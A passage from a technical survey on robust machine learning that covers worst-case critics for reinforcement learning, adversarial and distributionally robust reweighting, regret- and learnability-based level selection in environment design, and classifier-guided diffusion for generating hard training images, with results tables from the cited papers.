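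Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimate the damage instead. Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a network called a critic to predict the total future reward that remains if an attacker interferes at every later step:

1. Take a recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, the reward R and the next state.
2. Bound the outputs of the agent's policy over all observations within ε of the next state. This gives a set of actions that an attacker might induce.
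3. Find the action in this set for which the critic predicts the lowest future reward, q.
4. Train the critic to predict R + γq for the original state and action, where the discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
5. Update the policy to raise both its ordinary expected reward and the critic's worst-case prediction.

Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.9. The agent would normally choose a next action worth 10, but an attacker could make it choose one worth 4. The critic's target is then 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 instead of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation without approximation leads to the true worst-case value. If the set in step 2 is too large, the result is a lower bound on that value, and so an upper bound on the loss.

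The critic learns to predict a target and is never rewarded for harming the agent, so it is not an attacker network. It learns from steps the agent has already taken, so it needs no extra time in the environment. WocaR-RL also penalizes the policy for changing its output when the observation changes, with more weight on states where a bad action would lose more reward.

Liang and colleagues combined the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks. In the table, the first number is the average reward without an attack, and the second is the lowest average under any of five attacks.

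| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6157 / 2576 | 6289 / 3840 | 6032 / 4269 |
| Hopper | 3291 / 1232 | 3449 / 1529 | 3616 / 2390 |
| Walker2d | 3842 / 1224 | 4178 / 2248 | 4156 / 2722 |
| Ant | 5359 / 220 | 5469 / 2986 | 5596 / 3164 |

WocaR-RL had the highest worst-case reward on every task, and its reward without an attack was close to that of the other two. On Ant, its lead over PA-ATLA was smaller than the variation between episodes. The test was demanding because the attacks included attackers trained separately against each agent, and only the worst result out of 100 counted.

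WocaR-RL also took less time and fewer environment steps to train than PA-ATLA. On Hopper, it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, while PA-ATLA took 5.2 hours and 5 million. On Ant, it took 8.7 hours and 7.5 million steps, while PA-ATLA took 12.3 hours and 10 million. When Liang and colleagues stopped PA-ATLA on Ant after 7.5 million steps, its worst-case reward was only 1765. SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the policy's output but ignores future reward, took 8.9 hours on Ant and ended with a worst-case reward of −1296, so keeping the policy's output steady is evidently not enough on that task.

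The method does not provide a certificate. The critic is a trained network and can be wrong, and on tasks with continuous actions, step 3 uses a 50-step gradient search that may miss the worst action. For step 2, Liang and colleagues describe propagating bounds through the policy network, but they mention PGD in their implementation notes for the PPO experiments. If PGD supplied the range of actions, the range could be too narrow, and the results in the table would support the worst-case critic but not bound propagation.

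The notes for the Atari experiments don't have this problem. In BankHeist, the one game with a comparison against a learned attacker, WocaR-RL scored 879 under the strongest attack and PA-ATLA scored 757, each with a standard deviation of about 130.

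## Selecting hard cases by a score

A gradient can show how to make a pixel more harmful, but it is hard to use one to redesign a maze or decide which examples in a dataset to focus on. For these problems, one can collect candidates with little effort, score each by how the current model does on it, and train mainly on those with the highest scores. Scoring doesn't require an attacker network, but choosing the score is hard because some cases are difficult for reasons that make them useless or even harmful to train on.

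### The worst weights for a fixed dataset

The cheapest candidates are the training examples themselves. Ordinary training gives each of n examples the weight 1/n. Suppose the examples have losses L₁ to L<sub>n</sub> at the current model weights, and an adversary may shift weight towards the high losses at a price of τ per unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The worst weights q solve

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i L_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log(n q_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1 .$$

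With a multiplier ν for the constraint, setting the slope for each weight to zero gives

$$L_i-\tau\big(\log(n q_i)+1\big)-\nu=0 .$$

So log q<sub>i</sub> equals L<sub>i</sub>/τ plus a constant that is the same for every example. Since the weights must add up to one,

$$q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}} .$$

The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. P-DRO fits its language model to a version of this formula.

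If three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, then at τ = 1 the exponentials are 1.11, 1.65 and 7.39, and the weights are about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. The average loss rises from 0.87 with equal weights to 1.55. The parameter τ acts as a temperature. At τ = 0.5 the hardest example gets 93% of the weight, while at τ = 10 it gets 37%, slightly more than an equal share of 33%.

Training with these weights takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass already gives the losses. The sum in the formula runs over the whole dataset, but each training step uses only a batch, so a common fix is to normalise within the batch. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, reports that such normalisation was crucial in a successor to P-DRO that learns the weights.

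Another option is to cap the weights instead of penalizing uneven ones. If no weight may exceed 1/(αn), the worst-case weighting puts the maximum weight on the hardest fraction α of the data and none on the rest. The average loss over that fraction is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the three examples above and α = 2/3, it is (0.5 + 2.0)/2 = 1.25. Because the cut-off is abrupt, a tiny change in an example's loss can move it from full weight to none.

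Worst-group training computes the average loss for each group of examples and trains on the group with the highest average. Someone has to label the groups, but this can be worth the effort. In the P-DRO experiments on film reviews, accuracy on the worst group was more than twice as high with known groups as with the exponential formula.

Group averages also dilute the effect of wrong labels, which are a serious problem for the other two methods. With cross-entropy loss and τ = 1, an example's weight is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the label. A picture of a cat labelled as a dog, with p = 0.01, therefore counts as much as a hundred pictures that the model is sure about. CVaR can be worse, because if 1% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the rest well, CVaR with α = 1% trains almost entirely on mislabelled examples.

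### When hard examples harm robustness

Correctly labelled examples can also do harm. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how often a network misclassified the unaltered image during training. They then left out the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 images and continued PGD training at ε = 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with A³, an adaptive attack used for much the same purpose as AutoAttack.

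| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Wrong labels can't be the main reason PGD training does so poorly when given only the hardest images. A network trained normally on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% test accuracy, almost as much as one trained on only the 10,000 easiest (78.46%). With PGD training, the hardest images gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The easiest gave 61.63% and 39.56%. So the hard images contain usable information about their classes, but apparently very little that survives an attack.

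Lee and colleagues explain this by showing that an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. In a linear classifier with a sigmoid output σ, the training gradient for an example is proportional to 1 − σ(score), which is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right. If an attack lowers every score by 1, 1 − σ(score) rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy example with a score of 4, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard one with a score of 1.

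The network may then be able to fit the hard images only by memorising them. In PGD training, after a drop in the learning rate, test robustness began to fall just as the network began to fit the hardest images, so memorisation may account for much of robust overfitting. There is also a theorem that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy, but it assumes that hard examples have no feature that remains useful under attack on new data, and that assumption is most of what needs to be proved.

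Removing hard images does not reliably improve robust accuracy. Accuracy rose until about a fifth of the images were gone and then declined, and the gain was smaller at smaller ε. At 2/255, leaving out the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%. Even at 8/255, leaving out a tenth raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 52.56% but lowered it under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18%.

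A gentler method softens the labels in proportion to difficulty, so that the network isn't trained to be fully confident about its hardest images. It reached 54.03% under A³. Spreading the same amount of softening evenly over all images gave 51.99%, so the difficulty score seems to matter. The method added only about half a point when Lee and colleagues combined it with stronger training recipes.

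None of this contradicts standard adversarial training, in which PGD searches for the worst version of each image but every image counts equally. Exponential weights and CVaR would give extra weight to the images that are hardest after the attack, probably including many that the network did better without. Lee and colleagues didn't test these weightings, but their results are a good reason to be careful about combining either one with PGD.

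### Regret as a score for environments

In reinforcement learning, a program can generate new training environments instead of choosing from a fixed set. A level is one setting of an environment's free parameters, such as the layout of a maze or the roughness of the ground. The aim is to train an agent that copes with unfamiliar levels, whereas WocaR-RL protects an agent from false observations. The simplest approach, domain randomisation, trains on random levels.

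One could instead train on the levels where the agent earns least, but many of those will be impossible. A maze whose goal is walled off always gives the lowest return and teaches nothing. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for the same level. Writing V for the expected return, the regret of policy π on level l is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_l(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_l(\pi')-V_l(\pi).$$

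If the agent gets a return of 0.2 in a maze where 1 is possible, its regret is 0.8. In the walled-off maze, the best possible return is 0, so the regret is also 0. A minimax regret policy minimizes the highest regret over all levels.

The catch is that nobody usually knows the best possible return. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together:

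1. A designer builds a level piece by piece, for example by placing the walls of a maze.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play the finished level.
3. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The protagonist learns to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and the designer learn to increase it.

The designer earns no reward for an impossible level, because the antagonist fails on it too. If the networks reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none of them can do better by changing alone, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. In the original experiments, PAIRED agents transferred to new environments better than agents trained on random or lowest-return levels.

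The designer is an attacker network, and its task is harder than that of one that alters images. It receives no gradient through the level, only a single reward once the level is complete. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the designer must set more than 169 parameters in the maze task before it receives any reward. Both agents also keep changing, so a level that once earned a high reward may later earn none.

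They found two typical failures. In the mazes, the designer came to produce only a narrow range of sparse layouts. In a car-racing task, the designer found tracks that the antagonist could drive but the protagonist couldn't. The protagonist never caught up, so the designer had no incentive to build more interesting tracks, and the tracks became simpler. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track.

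### Replaying and editing random levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) does without the designer. It generates levels at random and keeps those with high estimated regret. In the version known as Robust PLR, each round goes one of two ways:

1. With some probability, generate a random level and let the agent play it without learning from it. Estimate the regret, and store the level if it scores higher than the worst one in a fixed-size buffer.
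2. Otherwise, draw a level from the buffer, train the agent on it and update its score.

The agent plays new random levels to score them, but trains only on the levels it replays. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains that learning from random levels pulls the agent towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of robustness. If the agent trains only on replayed levels and the process reaches an equilibrium, the result is a minimax regret policy, as with PAIRED. Playing levels without training on them roughly doubles the number of steps the agent must spend in the environment.

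The chance of drawing level i from the buffer depends on its rank by score and on how long ago it last came up:

$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-c_i}{\sum_j(c-c_j)} .$$

Here c counts the draws so far, c<sub>i</sub> is the count when level i last came up, β controls how strongly rank matters, and ρ balances the two parts. With three levels, β = 1 and ρ = 0, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The second part is necessary because a score reflects an older version of the agent. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) notes that the estimates drift out of date during training.

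PLR needs no antagonist because it estimates regret from the agent's own value network, which predicts future reward. Let δ<sub>k</sub> be the surprise at step k, meaning the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next moment, minus the prediction for this one. The positive value loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\max\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma w)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\ 0\Big),$$

where γ is the discount on future reward and w, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later surprises. It measures how much better than predicted things turned out, on the theory that an agent which can surprise itself still has room to improve. Another common estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the value network's predictions.

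Replay can only reuse levels that random sampling has already produced, as noted in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses replay and level editing to keep agents from learning the wrong goal. In a large space of levels, a random draw will very rarely be both solvable and challenging for a skilled agent.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that edits levels that already score well. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if its score is high enough. This works if small edits usually change the regret only a little. The mazes started as empty rooms and became complex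 without any network learning to design them.

### Search against a learned designer

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on small mazes and tested them on human-designed ones. ACCEL agents solved nearly all of the test mazes by the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), while Robust PLR, the next best method, stayed below 80%. In much larger random mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and PLR 25%, while PAIRED and the other methods failed. The PAIRED agents came from an earlier paper and had trained for about 250 million steps instead of 350 million, although they had received more weight updates.

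The gap was larger for a two-legged walking robot. The table shows the share of test runs the agents completed when five parameters controlled the terrain. ALP-GMM is an older method for choosing training levels.

| Terrain | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
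| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme mixed obstacles | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's lead comes partly from editing and partly from starting with the simplest possible levels. Starting simple mattered more in the walking task than in the mazes. An agent that meets impossible terrain too early may learn to stand still, because it loses 100 points for falling over. Someone using ACCEL therefore has to know what an easy level looks like, which is obvious for a maze but less so for a game of hide-and-seek.

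Mediratta and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ACCEL, then tried to fix the learned designer in two ways. The first is an entropy bonus, which rewards the designer and both agents for varying their choices. In the second, the protagonist also learns by imitating the antagonist, which has by definition done better on the levels that the designer favours. In one version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The table gives average solve rates on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with up to 25 blocks.

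| Method | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% ± 9 |
| PAIRED, one-way copying | 18% ± 3 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus | 45% ± 3 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and two-way copying | 39% ± 5 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and one-way copying | 59% ± 6 |
| Robust PLR | 64% ± 3 |

In the racing task, PAIRED with the entropy bonus and two-way copying clearly beat Robust PLR on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, so a learned designer can compete. But the best version of PAIRED varied by task. Two-way copying did best in racing, one-way copying in the 25-block mazes, and the entropy bonus alone in mazes with up to 60 blocks, where it came close to matching ACCEL. Anyone with a new task would have to try several versions, each of which requires training three networks.

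The same experiments help separate the effect of the designer from that of the score. Mediratta and colleagues replaced the learned designer with ACCEL's random edits but kept PAIRED's two-agent estimate of regret. This hybrid did better than PAIRED and worse than ACCEL in the walking task, and also did worse than ACCEL in the mazes. The researchers take this as a sign that positive value loss picks better levels than the two-agent estimate does.

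### When the regret estimate is wrong

A better score than PAIRED's may still estimate regret poorly. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *No Regrets* using JaxNav, in which a simulated robot navigates with distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and calculated the usual scores for each.

MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, whereas regret should fall as success rises on solvable levels. Positive value loss was somewhat more informative, but so noisy that many mastered levels scored about as high as useful ones. The agents therefore spent a good part of their training on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause. If the robot can't see most of the maze, the network may predict a return of 0.6 at the start of a level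 that the agent always solves for a return of 1. MaxMC then gives a regret of about 0.4 when the true regret is zero.

They propose scoring a level by its learnability,

$$p(1-p),$$

where p is the agent's success rate on it. Without an occasional success the agent gets no useful signal, and 1 − p is how much it could still gain. The score is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and to zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, including all the impossible ones. It is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

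Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), is simpler than PLR:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the agent play them for 2,000 steps each.
2. Calculate p for each level, and keep the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half the levels from this buffer and half at random.
4. Empty the buffer and start again.

To test robustness, they let each agent play 10,000 new random levels, all solvable, and picked out the α% on which that agent did worst. They then had the agent replay those levels, so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count, and averaged the success rate. This test applies CVaR, and it is a much better way than a handful of hand-made mazes to check the claim that these methods make agents robust.

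In JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, the standard maze task, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random ones. SFL also outperformed its competitors in a four-robot version of JaxNav, where none of the regret-based methods beat domain randomisation. The extra play in step 1 is practical on a fast simulator. In the single-robot task, Robust PLR was 80% slower than SFL.

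In JaxNav, an agent trained with a nearly exact regret score, 1 − p on levels known to be solvable, did about as well as SFL, so regret itself was not the problem. The same score did badly when impossible levels were included, because 1 − p is also 1 for those. Learnability gets most of the benefit without having to check which levels are solvable.

This score works only when each attempt either succeeds or fails and the environment has no randomness. A level decided by a coin flip always has a success rate of p = 0.5, so it keeps the top score although there is nothing to learn. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) suggests also measuring whether the success rate is changing, which would identify such levels.

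They use learnability in a more ambitious system, in which a language model writes new levels as short programs for Craftax, a survival game where agents gather materials, make tools and fight. For each new level, the system uses learnability to pick an older level from those the agent solves at least half the time, and the language model writes a variation on it. The language model also receives information about how the agent has been doing. Its weights stay fixed, so it is not an attacker network.

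This gave an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, which was ordinary training with no level selection. So neither PLR nor SFL helped in this game. They could choose only among terrain layouts, while the language model could also change the rules and the starting equipment. The choice of parent level mattered less on average. When the system picked parents at random, the return was still 46.44, but success against one late-game enemy fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

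### Levels with regret that training can't remove

Even when regret is computed exactly, selecting levels by it can favour those where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it earns 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while the best policy for a given level earns 1, so the regret is always 1. In ordinary mazes the maximum reward is 0.9, so the regret can't exceed 0.9.

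A method that selects for the highest regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. That agent still has a minimax regret policy, because no policy has a worst-case regret below 1. Scoring by learnability doesn't help, because guessing succeeds half the time, which again gives T-mazes the top score.

Beukman and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the game. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, first trains on high-regret levels for a fixed time. It then sets aside those levels and every level the agent couldn't tell apart from them, tries to preserve the agent's behaviour on them, and starts again on the rest. In theory, each round can only lower the worst regret among the remaining levels, and the original guarantee still holds.

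In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the answer was visible in some levels and hidden in others. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. When the answer was hidden, PLR and ReMiDi both succeeded about once in 64 tries, the rate expected from guessing. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right, but PLR still failed. In a simulated walking task with four different bodies, some levels required an action the agent had no way of knowing. After training, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344 on ordinary walking, while PLR scored between −50 and 126.

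These tasks were built to have regret that no training can remove. Beukman and colleagues say such regret has rarely been a problem in earlier benchmarks. They think one reason is that the usual estimates of regret are so inaccurate. If so, better estimates would make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in a lever game but may be impractical elsewhere.

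Selecting levels can also distort what an agent learns about things it can't see. Suppose a hidden switch is on the left in 90% of real buildings, but on the right in most high-scoring levels. The agent will learn to look on the right first. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* addresses this by training the agent on imagined steps in which the hidden facts occur at their true frequencies.

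### Conditions for convergence

The guarantees for PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL all apply only once training has reached an equilibrium, and there is no proof that it ever will. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove convergence for a simpler set-up with a fixed list of N levels. If y<sub>i</sub> is the probability of training on level i and s<sub>i</sub> is that level's score for an agent with weights θ, the problem is

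$$\min_\theta\max_y\ \sum_i y_i\,s_i(\theta)+\tau H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_i y_i\log y_i .$$

The entropy H(y) is log N minus the KL divergence of y from equal weights, so this is the reweighting problem from the start of the section with levels in place of examples. For a fixed agent, the worst distribution is again proportional to e<sup>s<sub>i</sub>/τ</sup>. The algorithm, NCC, moves y towards that distribution with gradient steps while the agent learns, rather than setting y to it directly.

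The entropy term makes the inner problem strongly concave, as a large enough distance penalty does in Sinha and colleagues' WRM. PAIRED's objective lacks this property because its designer is a neural network.

Under the theorem's conditions, some agent visited during training is close to a stationary point of the worst-case objective, though it need not be the last one. The conditions are fairly demanding:

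- Rewards and episode lengths are bounded, and the list of levels never changes.
- The agent's policy is smooth in its weights and gives every action at least some minimum probability. Every level keeps a minimum probability too.
- The score is exact regret or the negative of the return, so that whatever lowers the score also raises the return.
- The agent learns much more slowly than y changes. If M is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, y takes steps of about 1/M and the agent takes steps of about τ²/M³.

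These step sizes have the same form as those in Cheng and colleagues' theorem for moving data points, and they are even less practical here. The bound on M grows roughly with the square of the episode length, so doubling the length can multiply M by four and shrink the agent's steps by a factor of 64.

Monette and colleagues don't follow these conditions in their experiments. They train with PPO, mostly replace low-scoring levels with new ones during training, and often use learnability as the score, which breaks the link between score and return. They also extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by multiplying the spread of returns on a level by a factor that is largest when the level's average return is typical of the buffer. Without that factor, levels on which the agent did very badly could still score highly.

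In Minigrid, where regret could be calculated exactly, NCC with regret far outperformed the other methods on the worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a set of tasks with changing rules, NCC beat earlier methods by a wide margin, but only with learnability as the score, so the theorem doesn't cover that result. In Craftax, NCC and SFL did about equally well with the extended score, and both beat PLR with MaxMC. The choice of score seems to have mattered more there than how the level probabilities were updated.

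## Steering a pretrained generator towards hard examples

Replaying and editing levels finds hard cases by trial and error. An image generator allows a more direct search, because the classifier's gradient can steer each image during generation. The generator's weights stay fixed, so unlike the diffusion model in GAS-DRO, it is not an adversary network.

So far, steered images have mainly improved accuracy on ordinary test images. The evidence on attacks comes from two related methods, one that searches a learned set of image changes and another that generates varied training prompts for language models.

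### How guidance works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it sees real images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over dozens of steps. Its prediction also gives the slope of log p(x<sub>t</sub> | y), the direction in which the noisy image x<sub>t</sub> becomes more probable for a caption or class y. Guidance adds a second slope:

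$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)+\omega\,\nabla_{x_t} C(\hat x_0,y).$$

The criterion C measures how hard the image is for the classifier, and ω sets how strongly C affects the result. When ω = 0, sampling is ordinary.

A classifier can't judge an image that is still mostly noise, and finishing the image at every step just to check it would take far too long. The sampler therefore estimates the finished image from the current noise prediction ε:

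$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\xi_t}},$$

where ξ<sub>t</sub> rises from about 0 to about 1 as the noise disappears. Early estimates are blurry, but they show the main colours and shapes, which is enough for a useful gradient.

If the estimates were exact, guided sampling would draw images from

$$q(x\mid y)\ \propto\ p(x\mid y)\,e^{\omega C(x,y)} .$$

When C is the classifier's loss, this distribution maximizes the expected loss minus 1/ω times the KL divergence from the generator's own distribution. It has the same form as the exponential weights for a fixed dataset, but a generator can supply unlimited new images. Guidance still can't produce images to which the generator assigns zero probability.

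### Feedback from a trained classifier

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, used this kind of guidance to fill gaps in real datasets. Their main test was ImageNet-LT, a collection of 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 per class. They trained a classifier on the real images, generated about 1.3 million guided images to even out the classes, and retrained the classifier from scratch on the real and generated images together.

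Prompts containing only the class name often produced images of the wrong object. For "sorrel", the generator drew the plant, although the class in the dataset is the horse, and for "carpenter's plane" it drew wooden aeroplanes. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore also gave the generator a random real image from the class, and randomly dropped parts of that image's numerical description to keep the results varied.

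The table compares three criteria for steering the generator: the classifier's loss; a hardness score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its class; and the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Accuracy is measured on validation images, and the prompts and real-image conditioning used for generation are the same throughout. Rare classes have fewer than 20 real images. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones.

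| Criterion | All classes | Rare classes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 60.16% | 54.79% | 13.63 |
| Loss | 62.19% | 54.78% | 18.48 |
| Hardness score | 57.7% | 56.57% | 10.84 |
| Entropy | 65.7% | 57.7% | 21.36 |

Entropy gave the most useful images, but they were also the least like the real data as measured by FID, so a realism score is a poor guide to how well images will work in training.

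A plausible reason entropy beats loss is that it doesn't reward confident mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6, but the entropy is only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Guidance by loss keeps pushing an image further into the wrong class, until it may actually belong there. Guidance by entropy doesn't push it past the decision boundary, where entropy is highest. Learnability is similarly highest for levels that an agent solves about half the time.

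Guidance also helped on NICO++, a dataset of animals and objects in six settings such as grass and water. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and setting was 35.0% with real images alone, 32.66% with unguided synthetic images added, and 49.20% with entropy guidance. Some of the gain from guidance may come from the real images that accompanied the prompts, because the unguided version used text alone. Average accuracy was about 85% in every case.

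### Deliberate Practice

Feedback-guided synthesis consults the classifier only once. The same group made the process continuous in *Deliberate Practice*, described by Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. Here the classifier trains entirely on synthetic images, and real ones serve only to check its progress:

1. Generate a starting set with ordinary sampling, and begin training on it.
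2. Measure accuracy on real validation images at regular intervals.
3. If accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, generate a batch of new images, guided towards high entropy under the current classifier.
4. Add the batch to the training set, keep all the older images, and resume training at the same learning rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then finish with a phase in which the learning rate falls and no new images arrive.

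One run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, began training with 64,000 images and added 32,000 at a time. After eight additions, the run had used 320,000 images and the classifier reached 66.28% accuracy.

Deliberate Practice needed far fewer images than training on a fixed set of ordinary generated images. The table compares the two, with the same classifier design and number of training steps. ImageNet-1k is the full set of 1,000 classes.

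| Dataset | Fixed set | Accuracy | Deliberate Practice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 4 million images | 62.32% | 128,000 images | 62.68% |
| ImageNet-1k | 13 million images | 45.63% | 640,000 images | 47.91% |

For ImageNet-100, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues themselves state a more cautious saving of 7.5 times.

Longer runs of Deliberate Practice also needed fewer training steps than earlier work. On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice reached 74.3% accuracy with 1.9 million images and 100,000 steps, while the best earlier method reached 73.3% with 6.5 million images and 635,000 steps. On ImageNet-1k, it reached 55.1% with 9.1 million images and 200,000 steps, against 54% with 64 million images and 315,000 steps. These comparisons are less controlled because other groups trained the earlier classifiers. Training on real photographs gave much higher accuracy with far fewer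 images, reaching 88.5% on ImageNet-100 and 82.6% on ImageNet-1k.

In the ablations on ImageNet-100, guidance affected accuracy much more than the timing of new images did. The classifier reached 68.04% with guidance at ω = 0.05 and 61.58% without guidance (ω = 0), with everything else unchanged. Without guidance, adding images in batches rather than all at once made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to 66.70% at ω = 0.03 and 66.88% at ω = 0.07, so ω needs some tuning, although the value found on ImageNet-100 also worked on ImageNet-1k. Drawing new images twice as often as old ones made no difference.

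Scoring candidates, as in level replay, can have a similar effect. One generates a large pool of images without guidance and keeps those with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tried pools up to 18 times larger than the number of images they kept. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, but guidance still used about a fifth as much computation for similar accuracy, because every guided image was kept.

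Using the current classifier makes sense because which images are hard for it keeps changing. Images that it misclassified when they were added to the training set had often been easier for it earlier. In the class "school bus", the guided images had odd colours at first and unusual shapes and viewpoints later.

Training on the synthetic data gave better results than training on real photographs when the test images were drawings and other artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. On sketches, the ImageNet-100 classifier scored 52.0% after training on the synthetic data and 37.1% after training on photographs. But a classifier trained on an earlier set of unguided synthetic images scored 41.8%, so the generator's exposure to drawings in pretraining probably explains part of the lead. Training on photographs worked better on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they fool classifiers,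 with a score of 33.5% compared with 25.9% for Deliberate Practice.

### A generator with a difficulty setting

People often fine-tune a generator on the target dataset so that its images fit the task. *Training Data Synthesis with Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found that this made the images too easy. It defines an image's difficulty as 1 − c, where c is the probability that a trained classifier gives the correct class. About 80% of the fine-tuned generator's images had a difficulty below 0.1, and only about 16% fell in the most useful range.

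They found that range by adding generated images of varying difficulty to Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Real images alone gave 93.0% accuracy. Adding images with a difficulty below 0.1 raised it to 93.6%, and adding images between 0.1 and 0.5 raised it to 94.2%. Adding images above 0.5 lowered it to 92.0%.

Wang and colleagues labelled every real training image with its difficulty and fine-tuned the generator on the images, captions and difficulty labels together. A user can then request images of a class at a chosen difficulty. Fine-tuning only trains the generator to imitate real images with those labels, so it isn't an attacker network.

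| Dataset | Real images | Plus ordinary fine-tuned generator | Plus difficulty control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 81.9% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| Cars | 89.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 97.6% | not reported | 98.4% |

The gains on birds and cars are substantial, but those on Imagenette and Pets are too small to support a conclusion. On Imagenette, any average requested difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 worked about equally well, but 0.9 lowered accuracy to 93.2%.

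The method's advantage is that it learns what makes real images hard. For example, difficult images of garbage trucks showed crowded scenes, and difficult images of English springer spaniels included people. Its drawback is that the difficulty labels come from one classifier at one point in time so, unlike Deliberate Practice, it doesn't follow a new classifier's weaknesses as they change.

### Where generated images fall short

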